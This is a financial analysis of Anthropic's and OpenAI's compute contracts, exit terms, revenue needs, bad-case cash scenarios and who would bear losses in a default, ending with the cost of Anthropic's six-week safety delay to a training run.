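| Total | 900.9 | |

Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion a year. Its contracts alone will cost almost twice that over the next 12 months, and three times as much, or $117 billion, in an average year from then through 2030. Payments probably rise over that period as data centres open, so 2030 itself may cost well over $117 billion. The average is lower after 2030 only because Anthropic hasn't signed most of the contracts for those years yet.

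The total also leaves out some computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy without a fixed price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts this at $150 billion to $175 billion. Most of it is for Google's AI chips, due between 2028 and 2031, and the cost depends on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Adding the top of the range brings the total to about $1.08 trillion.

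The *Financial Times* used a total of about $1 trillion to estimate that Anthropic needs $602 billion of revenue a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) explains the calculation. A 20% return on $1 trillion is $200 billion of profit after tax. That requires $241 billion of profit before tax at a 17% tax rate, and $602 billion of revenue at a 40% operating margin.

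This calculation treats the commitments as money that investors put in at the start and expect a return on. But Anthropic will pay most of that money as rent and cloud bills over almost 20 years, much as a shop pays its rent out of sales. The $602 billion is far more than Anthropic needs to pay its bills, though it may be relevant to what would justify a very high share price.

### What Anthropic could cancel

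About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from agreements that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding financing or a site. The remaining $681.6 billion is 76% of the total, a little below the 80% some reports give.

Little of the flexible part falls due soon. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the flexible amount at $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that the earlier filing listed for the first 12 months. The other 94% is fixed, compared with 75% of later payments.

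The largest known contracts have very different exit terms. Those below come from Sean and from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Ends | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
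| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | mid-2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Spread evenly, the three cloud companies' minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

The SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would be free of both by July and would avoid at least $9.3 billion of payments before October. That is more than twice the $4.3 billion it lists as flexible for the whole year.

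There are two likely explanations. Anthropic may not count the SpaceX agreements as flexible yet, because it can't give notice until 2027. In that case it could avoid roughly $90 billion more than the filing suggests, and the fixed share of all commitments would be closer to two thirds. Or its totals may include only the SpaceX payments it can't avoid, in which case it will pay more than $70.7 billion this year if it keeps the capacity.

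Leases make up much of the rest. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. In a bad year, a lab can buy fewer chips, but it still owes rent on those it has agreed to lease.

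### Customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to recognise at the end of September would cover only a fifth of its computing payments for the next year, even if all of it arrived in time.

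Anthropic is trying to narrow this gap by offering large customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. These deals make its revenue safer but reduce its margin, so they help most if losing customers is a bigger risk to Anthropic than lower profit.

A mismatch like this is common in other businesses. A supermarket may sign a 20-year lease with no shoppers under contract because it knows roughly how much people in the area spend on food. Anthropic's revenue has risen in every quarter since the start of 2025, but that is a short record on which to base payments lasting until 2045.

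Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that the company plans its computing around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects growth to be higher about nine times out of ten. Anthropic hasn't published that case and has signed many of its largest contracts since then, so outsiders can't check whether it still leaves the same room for error.

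They can work out how much revenue the contracts require. In the third quarter, Anthropic's cash costs other than computing, such as salaries and fees to cloud marketplaces, took about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 73 cents for computing. At that rate, Anthropic needs revenue of about $97 billion over the 12 months to September 2027 to pay $70.7 billion without using its savings. To pay $117 billion, it needs about $160 billion a year.

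Its run-rate revenue at the end of October was $81 billion. It therefore needs to average about 20% more than that in the first year and about twice as much from then until the end of 2030. If revenue falls short, its savings have to cover the difference.

### OpenAI's shortfall and the $665 billion

OpenAI's forecasts are less reassuring. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion in total from 2026 to 2030. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, gives the main parts of that forecast:

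| OpenAI's forecast, 2026–2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 856 |
| Free cash flow | −278 |
| Other spending implied by these figures | about 262 |

OpenAI therefore expects to spend slightly more on computing than it earns from customers over the five years. Backers would have to cover that gap and all its other costs, including staff and marketing.

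Rolfes describes a larger figure, $665 billion, as OpenAI's cumulative cash burn through 2030, but The Decoder, summarising the same internal forecast, says it is what OpenAI expected to spend on training and running its models. The yearly figures support The Decoder, because they show cash burn of $218 billion from 2026 to 2029 and an inflow of $39 billion in 2030, which leaves a net shortfall of $179 billion. The $665 billion is therefore comparable with the newer $856 billion figure for computing, and the $179 billion with the newer $278 billion.

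Rolfes also says OpenAI burned about $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure is an operating loss, calculated from OpenAI's operating margin. The $3.7 billion figure is the better measure of cash burn.

OpenAI has changed its forecasts a great deal. In early 2025 it expected to burn $20 billion in 2027, and a year later it had raised that forecast to $57 billion. The five-year shortfall rose from $179 billion in early 2026 to $305 billion in May, then fell to $278 billion in September. An outsider should therefore test a range of dates on which the money could run out.

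OpenAI may not receive all of the March funding. Sacra's *OpenAI* reports that, of Amazon's planned $50 billion, $15 billion comes first and the other $35 billion depends on conditions. The table shows when OpenAI would run out of money with and without that $35 billion. For the September forecast, the calculation assumes that OpenAI breaks even in 2030 and that its shortfall until then follows the same pattern as before.

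| | Early 2026 forecast | September 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All $122 billion arrives | December 2028 | July 2028 |
| Amazon's $35 billion doesn't arrive | July 2028 | March 2028 |

The March funding could reportedly run out as early as 2028. All four dates exclude the money OpenAI is trying to raise now and a credit line of about $4.7 billion.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up than Anthropic's because OpenAI hasn't publicly filed a prospectus. Sacra lists $250 billion with Microsoft, about $300 billion with Oracle over roughly five years from 2027, and $138 billion with Amazon, for a total of about $688 billion. Rolfes puts all of OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at about $1.2 trillion, including deals with chipmakers, but warns that some of the figures overlap. For example, if a cloud company buys Nvidia chips to serve OpenAI, adding up the deals may count those chips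 twice.

Outsiders can't sort these amounts into fixed and cancellable payments. Rolfes gives a schedule of committed computing, with $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. The 2026 figure looks too low, because Microsoft alone recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Rolfes also compares the $80 billion for 2028 with a revenue forecast of $62 billion, but The Decoder gives that forecast for 2027.

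The forecast depends heavily on revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue over the five years were 10% below forecast and OpenAI spent as planned, the shortfall would grow by $84 billion to $362 billion. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, so it needs $23.6 billion in the second half to reach its 2026 target. That looks possible, since its annualised revenue was $40 billion in July.

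OpenAI planned to go public in the autumn of 2026 but postponed the listing, citing public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors told the *Financial Times* that the company also worried about how the market would value a business that was still losing money.

### Three bad cases for Anthropic

Anthropic has published enough to test what would happen if its plans went wrong. The table below covers the two years from October 2026 to September 2028. It starts with $249.5 billion, Anthropic's cash and investments in September plus the money from the listing. It leaves out the credit line because Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed.

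In the base case, revenue grows 20% a quarter, less than half the 47% of the third quarter. Computing costs $70.7 billion in the first year and $117.2 billion in the second, and other cash costs stay at 27% of revenue. The bad cases are:

- **Growth halves.** Revenue grows 10% a quarter.
- **Prices fall faster than costs.** Anthropic sells as many tokens as in the base case, but at prices 40% lower. Serving a token costs 20% less.
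- **New funding stops.** Every column assumes that Anthropic raises nothing for the full two years. The last row also removes the money from the listing, as if investors had refused to buy in November.

| $ billion | Base case | Growth halves | Prices fall | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year revenue | 109.2 | 86.6 | 65.5 | 51.9 |
| Computing | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other cash costs | 29.5 | 23.4 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
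| First-year result | +9.0 | −7.5 | −34.7 | −42.2 |
| Second-year revenue | 226.5 | 126.7 | 135.9 | 76.0 |
| Computing | 117.2 | 117.2 | 117.2 | 117.2 |
| Other cash costs | 61.2 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Second-year result | +48.1 | −24.7 | −42.5 | −75.4 |
| Money left | 306.6 | 217.3 | 172.3 | 131.9 |
| Money left without the listing | 189.0 | 99.7 | 54.7 | 14.3 |

The price cut does more damage than slower growth because it takes effect at once. Cheaper serving doesn't help much, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers fixed amounts. A 20% fall in the cost of serving a token would let its serving chips process 25% more tokens but wouldn't lower its bill. If customers bought all the extra tokens, revenue would be 25% below the base case instead of 40%. Anthropic would still lose money in the first year, but in the second it would nearly break even after computing and other costs.

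In the base case, a stop in funding alone has no effect because Anthropic is covering its own costs. It matters when sales disappoint, which is also when some of Anthropic's backers could withhold money. Zinner reports that Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request but can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google also held an option to buy shares alongside the listing. Buying shares under that option reduces the commitment by up to $10 billion, and Google did buy some. Amazon offers up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as computing capacity arrives.

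Broadcom's support instead takes the form of notes that pay Anthropic's rent on its chips, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic can use the notes to get through a difficult year, but at 9%, $10 billion of rent becomes a debt of $15.4 billion after five years.

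The result depends on the revenue assumption. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $67.8 billion a year, it would have about $210 billion left for computing through the end of 2030 after paying its other costs. Its computing contracts for that period total $451.6 billion. The $249.5 billion it has would just cover the gap of about $241 billion. Without the listing, it would run out of money in spring 2029.

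These estimates assume that Anthropic keeps its customers and buys no computing beyond its present contracts. They also spread the payments after September 2027 evenly, so they may overstate costs in 2028 and understate them in 2030. On these rough figures, Anthropic's contracts would not bankrupt it quickly if growth stopped, but they would consume nearly all the money investors have given it.

For OpenAI, new funding matters much more. Under its early 2026 forecast, it could get through 2027 without raising money, but it would start 2028 with $80 billion or less and need $85 billion that year. If it went without new investors in 2028, it would struggle to survive.

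### What a lab gives up first

A lab that is short of money can change prices and usage limits within weeks, but limits save little cash when computing contracts are fixed. If Anthropic stopped serving free users, Google and Amazon would still charge it the same minimum. The lab gains only if it can use the freed chips to serve paying customers or let a short-term contract lapse.

Competition may also rule out higher prices. OpenAI has cut its own despite needing more outside money.

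The next step is to close products, as OpenAI did with Sora, its app for generating video. Video takes a lot of computing per user, and OpenAI can use the same chips for coding tools that businesses pay for. Closing a product also frees staff, and it costs the lab little if the product brought in few subscribers.

Cutting development offers far more. Kahn puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion compute bill for development. (Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which can't be right if the total was lower. It may include other research costs.)

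But a lab can't simply stop paying for research chips either. It would have to use them to serve paying customers or rent them out, as SpaceX did when it rented xAI's chips to Anthropic. That works while computing is scarce, but if the lab is in trouble because demand for AI has fallen everywhere, other labs will have spare chips too.

Smaller developers that ran short of money have tended to lose their independence. Inflection AI, the maker of the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection survived as a company but stopped competing at the frontier. Three months later, Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the team of Adept, which was building AI agents. Adept said it would have had to focus heavily on raising money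 to keep developing its own general models.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, stayed independent with help from its suppliers. In 2024, new investors put in about $80 million. Suppliers reportedly forgave more than $100 million of debt and released the company from about $300 million of future payments. Contracts that look fixed can therefore become negotiable when a customer can't pay, because the supplier may prefer a smaller customer to a bankrupt one.

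These are weak guides to what would happen at Anthropic or OpenAI. Microsoft could afford $650 million, but few companies could take on a shortfall of $278 billion. A large supplier might instead forgive debts in return for more shares. Zinner notes that Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but that each investor can waive its own cap. Swapping debt for shares would make Anthropic more dependent on its suppliers even if it remained a separate company.

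### Who bears a default

If Anthropic defaulted, its shareholders would probably lose most of their money first. The next losses would fall on the companies that built or bought computing capacity for it. Global Data Center Hub notes that these companies carry the capacity on their own balance sheets and can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay.

The large cloud companies would lose future sales but keep the chips. Sean calculates that Amazon's minimum of $110 billion is about 19% of the sales backlog at its cloud business. Amazon could rent the capacity to someone else, though perhaps at a much lower price. It also has some protection on $6.2 billion of old loans to Anthropic, because when they fall due it can choose to recover them by keeping money it owes Anthropic under other agreements.

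Smaller landlords would be worse off, because they have borrowed to build for one lab, which may be their main source of rent. Their lenders would depend on backstops like those from Broadcom and Google, and on what the buildings and chips could still earn. Losses from an OpenAI default would spread in a similar way. 鲍 reports that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business all expect much of their future revenue to come from contracts with OpenAI.

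The Bank of England warned about this kind of chain in its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought that share prices still looked too high by some measures and relied on AI earning the profits investors expect.

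The Bank was warning about the financial system and did not predict that any particular lab would fail. Its warning helps explain why the losses from a default could exceed the unpaid bills. If one lab stopped paying, the kind of panic that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve described could raise borrowing costs for every data-centre company. Shares in cloud companies could fall at the same time, so pension funds that own both the shares and the bonds would lose on both.

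A lab that pays on time can also run into trouble if lenders stop funding its suppliers. Radar Digital reports that some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build sites. If they can't get it, the capacity may arrive late or not at all. Anthropic wouldn't have to pay for some of that capacity, but it would have fewer tokens to sell while its other payments were rising.

### Fixed payments when a lab delays training

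On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the yearly rate of its contracts, Anthropic will pay suppliers about $8 billion over those six weeks whatever it does with the chips.

Little of that money goes to waste, because Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and has been so short of capacity that it paid high prices for more. The larger cost is probably a later release of the next model. If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's growth by six weeks, the company would lose about $9 billion of revenue in the first year of the base case, or less than 4% of the money it has. The true cost should be lower, because existing models will account for some of the growth.

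A long pause would be more expensive, especially if rivals kept releasing better models. Suppose Anthropic's revenue fell by 5% a month from October's level while its other costs stayed the same. Its savings would still cover its contracts for about three years. A lab in that position has time to pause without running out of money, but its owners would lose more than $200 billion.

None of the known ways out of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft covers a decision to slow down for safety. If a pause reduced Anthropic's sales, Google could also defer funding tied to revenue. When signing new contracts, a lab that wants to be free to pause could ask for the right to postpone deliveries, though suppliers would presumably charge for it. OpenAI would find a long pause harder, because it would have to persuade investors to keep funding a company that had stopped trying to grow.
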